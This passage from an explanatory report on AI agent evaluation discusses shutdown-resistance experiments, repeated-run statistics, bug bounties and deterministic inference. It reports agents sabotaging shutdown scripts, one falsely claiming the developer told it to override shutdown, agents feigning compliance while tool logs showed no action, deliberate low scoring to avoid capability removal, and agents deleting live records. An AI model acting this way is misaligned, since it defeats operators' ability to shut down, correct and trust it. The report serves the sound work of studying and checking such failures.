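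A reader commenting on the forum version of Palisade's post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), tried that combination too. The reader suggested that these models act as if a hidden grader were scoring them, as one does during much of their training, and rewrote the prompt so that, once a shutdown notice arrived, the agent could earn points only by letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs per model with Palisade's code, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. With a line like "never run again" added, no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. The result for o3 is the most convincing, because the reader had adjusted the prompt while testing the other two models.

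### Was it ambiguity?

DeepMind bases its case on the agents' reasoning as well as the rates. When Gemini did not comply with the shutdown instruction, it always reasoned that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. DeepMind concludes that the agent did not know which instruction took priority. It sees the result as evidence of accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to unintended harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

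Google DeepMind makes Gemini, so it had a reason to prefer a harmless explanation. But BlueDot's participant also put instructions modelled on DeepMind's into Palisade's code, and o4-mini went from sabotaging the shutdown in about 15% of runs to never doing so.

Palisade mainly answers that the behaviour persisted under its strictest prompts. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* covers a later update in which o3 still sabotaged some shutdowns and the rate for Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade listed survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible causes, but said that they "can't be the whole explanation". DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. DeepMind took this as more evidence that small changes in wording have large effects,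 but acknowledged that a mild preference for self-preservation remained possible.

DeepMind's results show that wording has a large effect, but "ambiguity" seems the wrong name for the cause, since few people would find Palisade's strictest prompt ambiguous. A strong tendency to finish the task, which only some instructions override, fits both teams' results better. It also fits the explanations Palisade's agents gave when asked. They often admitted disabling the script and said they had needed to complete the task.

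DeepMind's successful prompt also made two changes at once. It put shutdown first, and it told the agent to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently to accept the shutdown, which counted as non-compliance under the strict rule. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the second instruction, which told agents how to comply.

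Commenters on DeepMind's post also objected that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. One commenter argued that the agents had followed this logic and that a firm instruction had merely outweighed it. Developers can forbid resistance to shutdown, but they cannot write a rule for every harmful step that would help an agent finish its work. A member of DeepMind's team replied that resisting shutdown to finish one task is different from seeking to survive whatever the task, and that the experiment gave no real evidence of the second. The commenter thought that resisting shutdown to finish a task was already the worrying kind of reasoning.

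Both sides accept the test results. They disagree about whether future agents will still prioritize explicit instructions when they have longer tasks and more ways to act, so more runs of the same test would not settle the argument.

### Why the trace does not settle the motive

A trace from Palisade's experiment can prove that an agent overwrote the script, but it rarely shows why. One agent wrote that a shutdown would keep it from completing the task "(and from ever running again!)", which a reader could cite for either explanation. Another claimed the developer had told it to override the shutdown, when its instructions were the opposite. OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning, so Palisade had to rely on accounts the agents gave afterwards.

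Changing a condition can test an agent's stated reason if the reason implies what effect the change should have. Palisade's agents often wrote that they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, and the developer's instructions ranked higher. If that were the real cause, moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's prompt should have reduced sabotage but, as noted earlier, sabotage increased. Reading more traces might only have revealed more agents giving the same reason.

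Gemini's reasoning also suggested a cause that the five conditions did not isolate. In some runs, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle and whether the real challenge was to get around it. DeepMind had Gemini classify the reasoning, with people checking a sample, and found this suspicion in 33% of non-compliant runs without a shutdown instruction and 89% of those with one. The clarified prompt may have worked because it settled the agent's priorities, or because it made clear that the shutdown was not part of the puzzle. To tell which, someone would have to make the setting more believable without changing the instructions.

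Two later studies, both advised by the DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, develop this method. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson recommend reading an agent's reasoning to find possible causes, then changing the prompt or environment to test them. In one of their tests, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding pitch for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product to track an ethnic minority. The agent disclosed the problem to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files cut this to 35%. That was about three times the effect of any other single change, even though the agent cited another reason more often than ethics.

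The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several causes together. They found that some causes had a visible effect only after they had removed stronger ones. So if changing one factor makes no difference, that is poor evidence that the factor is irrelevant. This is another reason to be careful with DeepMind's replacement warning.

Changing only one thing in a test is also hard. Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read a document stating that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would block its deployment and get some of its abilities removed. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, although the result looks like self-preservation. When the researchers clarified what the user wanted, these low scores fell to about 4% of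 runs, close to R1's ordinary error rate.

They conclude that confusion fully explained the behaviour. But their changes also made the threat less prominent. One version put it under a comment telling models to ignore it, and the other moved it to a change log at the bottom of the document. A model that cared about the threat might also have scored higher after those changes. A cleaner test would state plainly that the user wants the best possible score and leave the threat where it was.

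### Newer models

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade Research wrote that research of this kind mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal less about when and why. The group planned to vary prompts, environments and models systematically. In February 2026, it reported a version of the test with a robot. As before, telling the agent to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

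Two larger studies from late 2026 show whether similar behaviour appears in newer models and under different test designs, but these differences mean they cannot confirm Palisade's original rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded agent sessions and recorded what the model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models, which could confirm that the request was genuine by checking a signature. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 11.7% of tests built from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in every setting.

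In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the named operator it referred to. On the same benchmark, non-compliance rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. This suggests that doubt about who sent the request explains much of the resistance. It cannot explain all of it, because in sessions recorded from real software developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Reading the responses would often not reveal the cause, since on another benchmark, SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in 52% of the non-compliant ones.

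Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand work to a replacement. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition counts such behaviour whatever the reason, so these figures measure how often it occurred and don't establish a motive. In 43% of the cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, and only the tool log showed that it had never taken the promised step.

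To investigate causes, Zhang and colleagues wrote variants of 12 scenarios, each reducing one pressure, such as how severe the consequences were for the agent or whether anyone would review its decision. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, it blocked the outcome in 12% of runs, down from 24%. This was the only change that reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, though four others reduced the cases in which they cited the task.

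That is better evidence than Palisade's experiment gave that a threat to the agent itself can matter, because the change in conditions and the stated reasons both support this. It still does not prove that the agent has a drive to survive. An agent concerned only with its task would also have less reason to resist restrictions than deletion, because it could often continue much of its work under restrictions.

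## Repeated benchmark runs: confirming how often an agent fails

Palisade Research and Google DeepMind ran most of their shutdown tests hundreds of times. But benchmark scores for agents usually come from a single pass, in which the agent attempts each task once and the evaluator reports the share it solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such a score changes when the same test is run again. The study looked at success in programming, but the same statistics apply to any outcome that a grader marks yes or no, including misbehaviour.

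### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. For each problem, the agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding (DeepSWE-preview), and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures, 0 and the value its developers suggest. They repeated the full benchmark ten times for each of the 12 combinations, which gave 60,000 runs.

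Within each combination, the best and worst passes differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The widest gap came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 scored 60.6% on one pass and 66.6% on another. No combination had a smaller spread at temperature 0 than at the suggested setting. Temperature 0 clearly doesn't make scores repeatable, but ten passes give too rough an estimate of spread to show that it makes them noisier. Numerical noise on the servers remains at temperature 0, and tools can vary too.

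Temperature 0 can also change the measured failure rate. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An investigator who chooses 0 hoping for steadier results may measure a rate that doesn't apply to the agent as people use it.

Runs diverged almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. One run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Most differences in wording matter less than this, so the first differing token doesn't show when two runs began to act differently.

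An average over 500 tasks also hides much of the variation, because tasks that flip from pass to fail offset tasks that flip the other way. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical runs at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed result. Newer models also vary, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026) found that, over three repeats of a web development benchmark, grades had a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8.

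### The same tools with different arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared tool calls instead of tokens. Six models each made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, which gave 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.

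Yagubyan scored how alike the runs were from 0 to 1. The order of tools scored 0.87 on average, but the arguments (the details passed to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase) scored 0.69. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 when requests were vague, compared with 0.72 when they were clear. The instruction to "tidy up" a customer database is a vague request.

In 60% of cases, runs first differed within the first two steps, so Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could check just the first two tool calls. But these tasks took only two or three calls on average, so their runs had far fewer later steps at which they could first differ than the runs of an agent that works for hours.

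For the models and tasks with the most consistent tool order, 90.2% of runs produced correct results, against 61.2% for the rest. Consistency of tool arguments made no clear difference, and Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. That conclusion doesn't apply to destructive actions. Two runs of the database test can call the same delete tool at the same step and differ only in the rows they pass to it, yet one may delete a customer with an open order while the other doesn't.

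A single trace may not reveal this kind of variation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents five times on identical inputs. With Llama, an open-weight model, the runs diverged on 35 of 50 tasks at a near-zero temperature and on all 50 under ordinary sampling. The orders an agent placed for the patient could differ between runs, and a trace contains no sign that an order is missing.

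### What three failures in 40 runs can show

In the database example, the evaluator saw three deletions in 40 runs, or 7.5%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 20%. If the true rate were 1.6%, only about 2.5% of 40-run experiments would produce three or more deletions. If it were 20%, about the same share would produce three or fewer. The evaluator has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that the agent deletes live records between once in 60 runs and once in five.

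Suppose a second team does 20 runs, twice as many as the developer, and also sees no deletions. If the true rate were 7.5%, 20 runs would still show no deletions 21% of the time. The interval for the team's result runs from 0 to about 17%, which includes 7.5%, so the result does not rule out that rate.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a team needs to run the benchmark enough times that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where n is the number of runs and p is the agent's true failure rate.

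| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 1.6% | 186 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The second team doesn't know the true rate. If it plans for 7.5% and does 39 runs, but the rate is 1.6%, it will see no deletions more than half the time. A team that wants a result of no deletions to count against the evaluator's report should plan for the low end of the interval, which means 186 runs.

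### When two results conflict

Two results conflict when the difference between them is too large to put down to chance. If both teams tested the same agent under the same conditions, the three deletions could have occurred in any of their 60 runs. The chance that all three would occur in the evaluator's 40 runs is (40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58), or 29%, so the results don't conflict and it is sensible to pool them. Pooling gives 3 deletions in 60 runs, or 5%, with an interval from 1.0% to 13.9%.

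With 40 clean reruns instead of 20, the same calculation gives 12%. If the true failure rate were exactly 7.5%, the chance of 40 clean runs would be 4%, but the evaluator's figure is itself uncertain, which makes the evidence much weaker. The second team would need 67 clean runs for the same calculation to give less than 5%, the usual cut-off.

Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. If a developer says an update halved the deletion rate from 7.5% to 3.75%, an outsider would need roughly 590 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For whole benchmarks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between passes, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full passes per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) made 924 runs under each condition, and its intervals still extended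 2.2 to 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the averages of six agent-model pairings all differed from one another by less than one standard deviation of a typical pairing's own runs.

### Many runs of one task

All 40 of the evaluator's runs used the same database and instruction. Another 4,000 runs would give a very precise failure rate for that test but reveal little about the rate on a different company's database, which might have no empty "last login" fields. Runs on one task share whatever makes that task easy or hard, so they aren't independent evidence about other tasks.

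The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much this matters. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variation in results into a part between tasks, because some are harder, and a part within tasks, because the agent does differently on the same one each time:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

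An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) near 1 means that each task has much the same result every time, and one near 0 means that the result depends mostly on the run. With 64 runs per question on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30, so about 70% of the variation was between runs of the same question. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63. Estimates from few runs come out too high. For example, GPT-4o's was 0.43 after two runs per question.

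A high ICC makes repeats of one task less useful for a claim about tasks in general. If the ICC for database clean-ups were 0.6, four runs on each of ten databases would give an evaluator as much information about clean-ups in general as 14 independent runs. Forty runs on one database would be equivalent to fewer than two. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise adding tasks before adding repeats when the budget is fixed. If variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, splitting 400 runs evenly across 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%. Their paper also gives a simpler formula for the confidence interval that treats every run as independent, which would make the interval too narrow for a claim about tasks in general.

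They also propose trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it, which is too strict. If an agent's success rate rose from 50% to 90% on every task, the improvement would be real, but the ICC would be 0 both before and after.

This advice applies to claims about the agent in general. Someone checking whether the evaluator's own test produces deletions should repeat that test.

### Picked runs and tuned prompts

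All these calculations assume that the evaluator reported every run. If an agent deletes live records in 1% of runs, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing a deletion at least once. The trace from that run can support a claim that the deletion happened, but a reader who sees only that trace may assume that such failures are typical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a similar practice in benchmark scoring, picking the best run after seeing the results, as an error.

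The rule for combining attempts can have a similar effect. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. An evaluator who counts a task as a failure if the agent misbehaves even once will likewise report a higher failure rate the more attempts the agent makes.

Tuning a prompt until the failure appears can overstate the failure rate, and it can produce a prompt that few users would ever write. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 wordings, 20 runs each, and the true failure rate is 5% for all of them. There is about a 90% chance that at least one wording will show three or more failures, which looks like a rate of 15% or higher. If the evaluator publishes that wording and its rate, a second team will probably find far fewer failures, even though nobody has been dishonest. The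 evaluator can avoid this by settling on a wording, running it again and reporting only the new runs. The tuned prompt may really cause more failures, but fresh runs don't show whether users would write it.

The Misalignment Bounty, a contest that Palisade Research held in 2025, required something like a fresh run. Contributors submitted a prompt and a packaged copy of the environment, and the organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in it themselves. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report 295 submissions and nine prizes. They acknowledge that contributors could refine a submission until it passed, and that they didn't try variations of the prompts. The judging criteria also included "viral potential". The winning cases are evidence that agents can behave in these ways, but nine in 295 isn't a failure rate. The organisers published the submissions, but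 nobody has a count of the attempts that contributors discarded before submitting.

Collections of users' reports have the same gap on a larger scale. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents from public posts and labels them "Reports, not verified events." It classes 17.2% of them as destructive actions. That is a share of complaints, not of all agent sessions, and people rarely post about sessions in which an agent behaved well.

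An evaluator can bias the estimated failure rate by choosing when to stop. If the evaluator had planned to keep running the agent until the third deletion, and that came on run 40, 3 in 40 would tend to overstate the rate. The unbiased estimate under that rule is 2 in 39, or 5.1%.

### What a report has to disclose

For the 7.5% figure to be checkable, the evaluator would have to disclose:

- every run it started, including trial runs and crashes, with a reason for each exclusion
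- when it decided how many runs to make, and why it stopped
- every prompt it tried, and which runs came after it had settled the final wording
- how it chose the tasks, and the result for each one
- how many attempts it made per task and how it combined them
- its rule for counting a deletion, and whether it wrote the rule before seeing results
- the model version, dates, harness, sampling settings and limits on time and steps

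Published work falls well short of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations, and eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. Only one person did the scoring, so the figure is imprecise. None of the eight disclosed what their runs cost, which could help reveal unreported runs, since a bill for 4,000 runs would not fit a report of 40. The software usually doesn't show how many runs are missing either. Masters and colleagues audited the code behind agent scores and found 31 cases in which it dropped failed runs with no visible counter, and 11 in which it silently counted them in the score.

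A disclosure list relies on the evaluator's honesty. Publishing a hash of the test plan in advance would expose later changes to the plan, but not runs made before the hash was published.

### Bug bounties and rare failures

Some companies set a minimum reproduction rate instead of using statistics. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bug bounty for safety problems, which pays outsiders who report them. It covers attacks in which text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's agent, but the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time." For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" and sets no percentage in the announcement. However, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* mentions a rule that issues must be consistently reproducible, and SecurityWeek reports payments of up to $7,500 for severe issues that meet it.

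Other companies set no figure but accept fewer kinds of reports. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 requires enough detail to reproduce the issue. It excludes problems with the model's content and responses, which people can report by email instead. Google's AI bounty excludes alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek.

Reproducibility is worth demanding for practical reasons. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that when Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they've made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem occurs about once in a hundred tries. Testing for that last possibility would take 299 runs for one report. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, notes of OpenAI's separate security bounty that a reliable demonstration also helps engineers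 isolate the bug. It makes a repair easier to test too, since five clean runs after a fix are good evidence that a failure no longer happens half the time.

Even as a filter, "50% of the time" needs a specified number of attempts. An attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten tries, so a valid report could easily fail a short check.

The more serious objection is that the threshold excludes rare catastrophic failures. If an agent wipes a customer database once in 1,000 runs and companies run it 10,000 times a day, it destroys about ten databases daily, but its failure rate is only 1/500 of the threshold. The threshold is questionable even for hijacking, because an attacker who shows the same text to 1,000 agents needs only a 1% success rate to control ten of them.

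A bounty programme could handle such reports by first checking that the failure happened. The company usually runs the product, so if it still has the logs, it can look up the session instead of trying to reproduce the failure. It can judge the severity from what the agent did, and then estimate the rate itself, since thousands of runs are easier for it than for the person who sent the report. This would require the report to identify the session, and the company to have permission to read it. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google would explore ways to gather the metadata needed to reproduce such bugs while protecting users' privacy.

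## One prompt sent a thousand times: when a model's output can be repeated exactly

Someone without access to a company's logs could check what an agent's model wrote by sending the same prompt again, but only if the model gives the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of whether a model does.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with the temperature set to 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then changed how the server did its arithmetic and repeated the test, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

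### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation. The order of addition can therefore change the result, as in this example from Thinking Machines Lab, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding drops the 0.1 because the number it is added to is so large. A model scores each candidate token by adding up long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores.

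Many engineers thought the order varied because a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs these models, splits its work among many cores that finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the cause. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit. The order of addition changes because of how servers share their chips among users:

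1. The server processes requests from many users together, as a batch. Requests join and leave the batch between one token and the next.
2. The GPU's software divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. In an example from Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, a lone request has its sum shared between two processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor takes whole sums and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.
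3. The two orders can round differently. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,010 in the first order and 1,000 in the second.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one comes out on top.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the texts drift apart.

The answer depends on the size of the batch, which varies with traffic that no single user can see, but not on what other users wrote. The server would produce the same outputs again if it received exactly the same set of requests. A provider could therefore in principle repeat an old answer if it had recorded everything the server was processing at the time.

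Rounding rarely changes a token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then under simulated traffic. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most answers differed again almost immediately.

### Adding in a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab's fix, batch-invariant computation, makes the server divide each sum the same way whatever the batch size. For example, one part of the calculation compares a new token with all the earlier ones. An ordinary server might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when it needs to keep four cores busy, and into fewer groups at other times. The modified server always uses groups of 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232.

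Using a fixed division is slower because most batches would run faster with a different one. In Thinking Machines Lab's timing test on a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fix. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for serving models. Across 50 trials, one of its tests produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

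By November 2026, another serving program, vLLM, offered the same feature for dozens of open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The feature works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, though it used to require a chip from one of two recent NVIDIA series. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still calls the feature a beta.

The slowdown can be much worse on large, busy servers. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation cut throughput by up to 74% on large models. It can also slow down users who don't need repeatable output. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server processed 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 asked for repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole server to about 415 tokens per second.

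Both teams built cheaper alternatives:

- LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, writes at full speed and then recalculates the tokens in groups of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, it goes back and continues from there. With one repeatable request in 11, it produced 911 tokens per second. Users can turn it on for a single request, and the team names safety audits as one use.
- CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each new prompt alone and then fills the batch with dummy requests so that its size never changes. It was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant computation. The team's test of repeatability produced at most eight tokens per prompt, which is too short to catch many changed tokens. But the tokens' probabilities also matched exactly, and that is a much more sensitive check.

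These methods can't recover a text that an ordinary server has already produced. In the Feynman test, the modified server always wrote the same text, which could match at most one of the 80 earlier versions. The most common version appeared 78 times among the original 1,000 texts, so the modified server would match a randomly chosen one at most 7.8% of the time. An evaluator who wants others to be able to repeat a run exactly has to use deterministic serving from the start or send requests one at a time on a private machine. The second option works because the batch never changes, but it is slow.

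### What a seed fixes

At temperatures above 0, repeating an output exactly also requires the same seed. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the server uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed always give the same token.

The seed doesn't fix the scores themselves. On an ordinary server, rounding can change them enough for the same seed to select a different token. Seeds are only fully reliable when the arithmetic is repeatable too. Zhao and colleagues set out what has to stay the same for their system to guarantee identical output:

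- the prompt
- the model's weights and the number format used for the arithmetic
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed
- the serving software, including its version
- the type of chip, and how many chips share the model

Small differences in hardware can prevent an exact match. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) generated text with Llama 3 on an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada GPU and tried to reproduce it on an NVIDIA A40. The check failed although nobody had tampered with the text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the number of GPUs and the number format can change a model's accuracy as well as its wording, even at temperature 0.

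### Repeating an agent's run

Changed tokens matter more for agents because their runs are long. Suppose each token has one chance in 10,000 of differing from the original. A 1,000-token answer would repeat exactly about 90% of the time, but a 50,000-token run would do so only about 0.7% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). For the longer run to have an even chance of repeating exactly, the rate would have to fall to about one in 72,000. Real changes are less evenly spread, since they happen where two tokens have nearly equal scores.

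An agent also acts on its output, so a changed token in a search term can alter every later prompt. Even if the model's output repeats exactly, the tools can return different results unless the investigator substitutes the recorded ones.

An investigator can avoid most of this by sending the recorded prompt for each reply separately and comparing the new reply with the recorded one, so that a mismatch in one reply doesn't affect the next. If the 50,000 tokens consist of 250 replies of 200 tokens each, then at the same rate of one changed token in 10,000, about 245 of the replies should match. If the delete command in run 17 of the database example came in a reply of that length, it would have about a 98% chance of matching.

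Chong and colleagues use the same idea within a single answer. They give the model the prompt and the first part of the recorded answer, and have it write the next part. Checking the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.6 seconds, while generating the whole answer took 32. Their method requires an exact match, so it needs identical hardware and software. Other methods, such as Token-DiFR, tolerate small mismatches.

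### Why outsiders can rarely do this with closed models

If a model is open-weight, an outsider can download the weights, install the same software and rent the same chips, but the provider of a closed model controls all three.

| What has to match | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | anyone can download them | the provider can change or retire them |
| Software and chips | the evaluator can publish them | the provider chooses them |
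| Effect of the batch | deterministic serving removes it | other users' traffic affects it |
| Seed and temperature | the outsider sets both | some models accept neither |
| Full prompt | the trace contains it | it may include reasoning that outsiders can't resend |

Providers that offer seeds don't promise exact repetition. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that returning the same response to the same seed is a "best effort". OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes outputs as "mostly deterministic" and says each response includes a fingerprint that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. A changed fingerprint means that the system is different, but Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

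Some newer models give users less control than older ones. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't accept a custom temperature or return the probabilities of its tokens. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main interface, lists neither a seed nor a temperature setting. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, so nobody can run that model at 0 on AWS. Some older models still accept other temperatures, but Anthropic warned in 2025 that even a temperature of 0 does not make results fully deterministic.

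OpenAI's model names are no more reliable than deepseek-chat. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models processed images. It kept the names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix could have changed the behavior of an agent that works from screenshots. OpenAI also regularly points the name chat-latest to newer models. Anthropic puts dates in some model names, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but not in newer ones such as claude-opus-5-5. Neither kind of name identifies the chips or the serving software.

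Even the prompt can be impossible to reproduce. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that the harness sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that these blocks work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If an outsider resends a recorded conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's server removes the blocks and the model answers without them. The response lists the removed blocks only if the request turns on an optional feature, so the outsider could easily mistake the result for a fair repeat. To have a claim about this model checked, an evaluator would have to link accounts with the outsider or send the requests on the outsider's behalf.

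### What an exact repeat can prove

Suppose the evaluator in the database example had used an open-weight model with deterministic serving, and had published the full setup and the seed for run 17. The developer could then send the recorded prompt and see whether the model writes the same delete command. If a 200-token reply matched exactly, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. Unlike with an ordinary rerun, both sides would then have to accept that this model, given this prompt and seed, writes that command, and neither would have to trust the other.

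A mismatch is much weaker evidence, since a different software version could cause it. A match confirms only what the model writes in response to the recorded prompt, and an evaluator could have invented the tool results in that prompt. If the evaluator had added a false message from an administrator asking for the records to be deleted, the model's reply would still repeat exactly. A match also does not show that the database carried out the command.

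Exact repetition also doesn't measure how often the agent fails with other seeds. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs will happen every time with a seed that produces it, so it could pass OpenAI's 50% threshold for bug bounties if the rule allowed a fixed seed. Running that seed 40 times would give no more information about the rate than running it once. Deterministic serving at temperature 0 has the same problem. If the tools also returned the same results, the agent would delete the live records either in every run or in none.

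*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether because it treats variation as essential to how these models work. This is a good reason not to judge a model by a single repeatable answer, but a weaker one for giving up repeatability, since an evaluator can use many seeds and make each run repeatable.

Doing so would make a rate claim easier to check. If the evaluator used seeds 1 to 40 and published the outcome for each, an outsider could repeat all 40 runs and confirm that three of them contained deletions. A missing seed would be obvious, and the outsider could run it. The outsider could then try seeds 41 to 400. If 30 of the 400 runs contained deletions, the rate would still be 7.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would narrow from 1.6–20% to about 5–10.5%. New seeds would also help expose an evaluator who had searched for a range of seeds with unusually many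 failures.

Claims about why an agent failed still need many seeds. If an investigator added an explanation of the "last login" field to the prompt, kept the seed fixed and found that the agent no longer made the deletion, the added explanation might not be the reason. A trivial change, such as an extra comma, could also have changed an early token and therefore the rest of the run.

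## Token-DiFR: checking that a trace came from the model it names

Most servers don't use deterministic serving, so an outsider who resends a recorded prompt will often see some tokens change even if the trace is genuine. An accuser could therefore invent a damning trace and blame numerical noise when the model fails to reproduce it. A developer whose agent did delete live records could also disown the trace by pointing to the same kind of mismatch. To judge between them, an outsider has to know whether numerical noise would produce mismatches like the ones observed.

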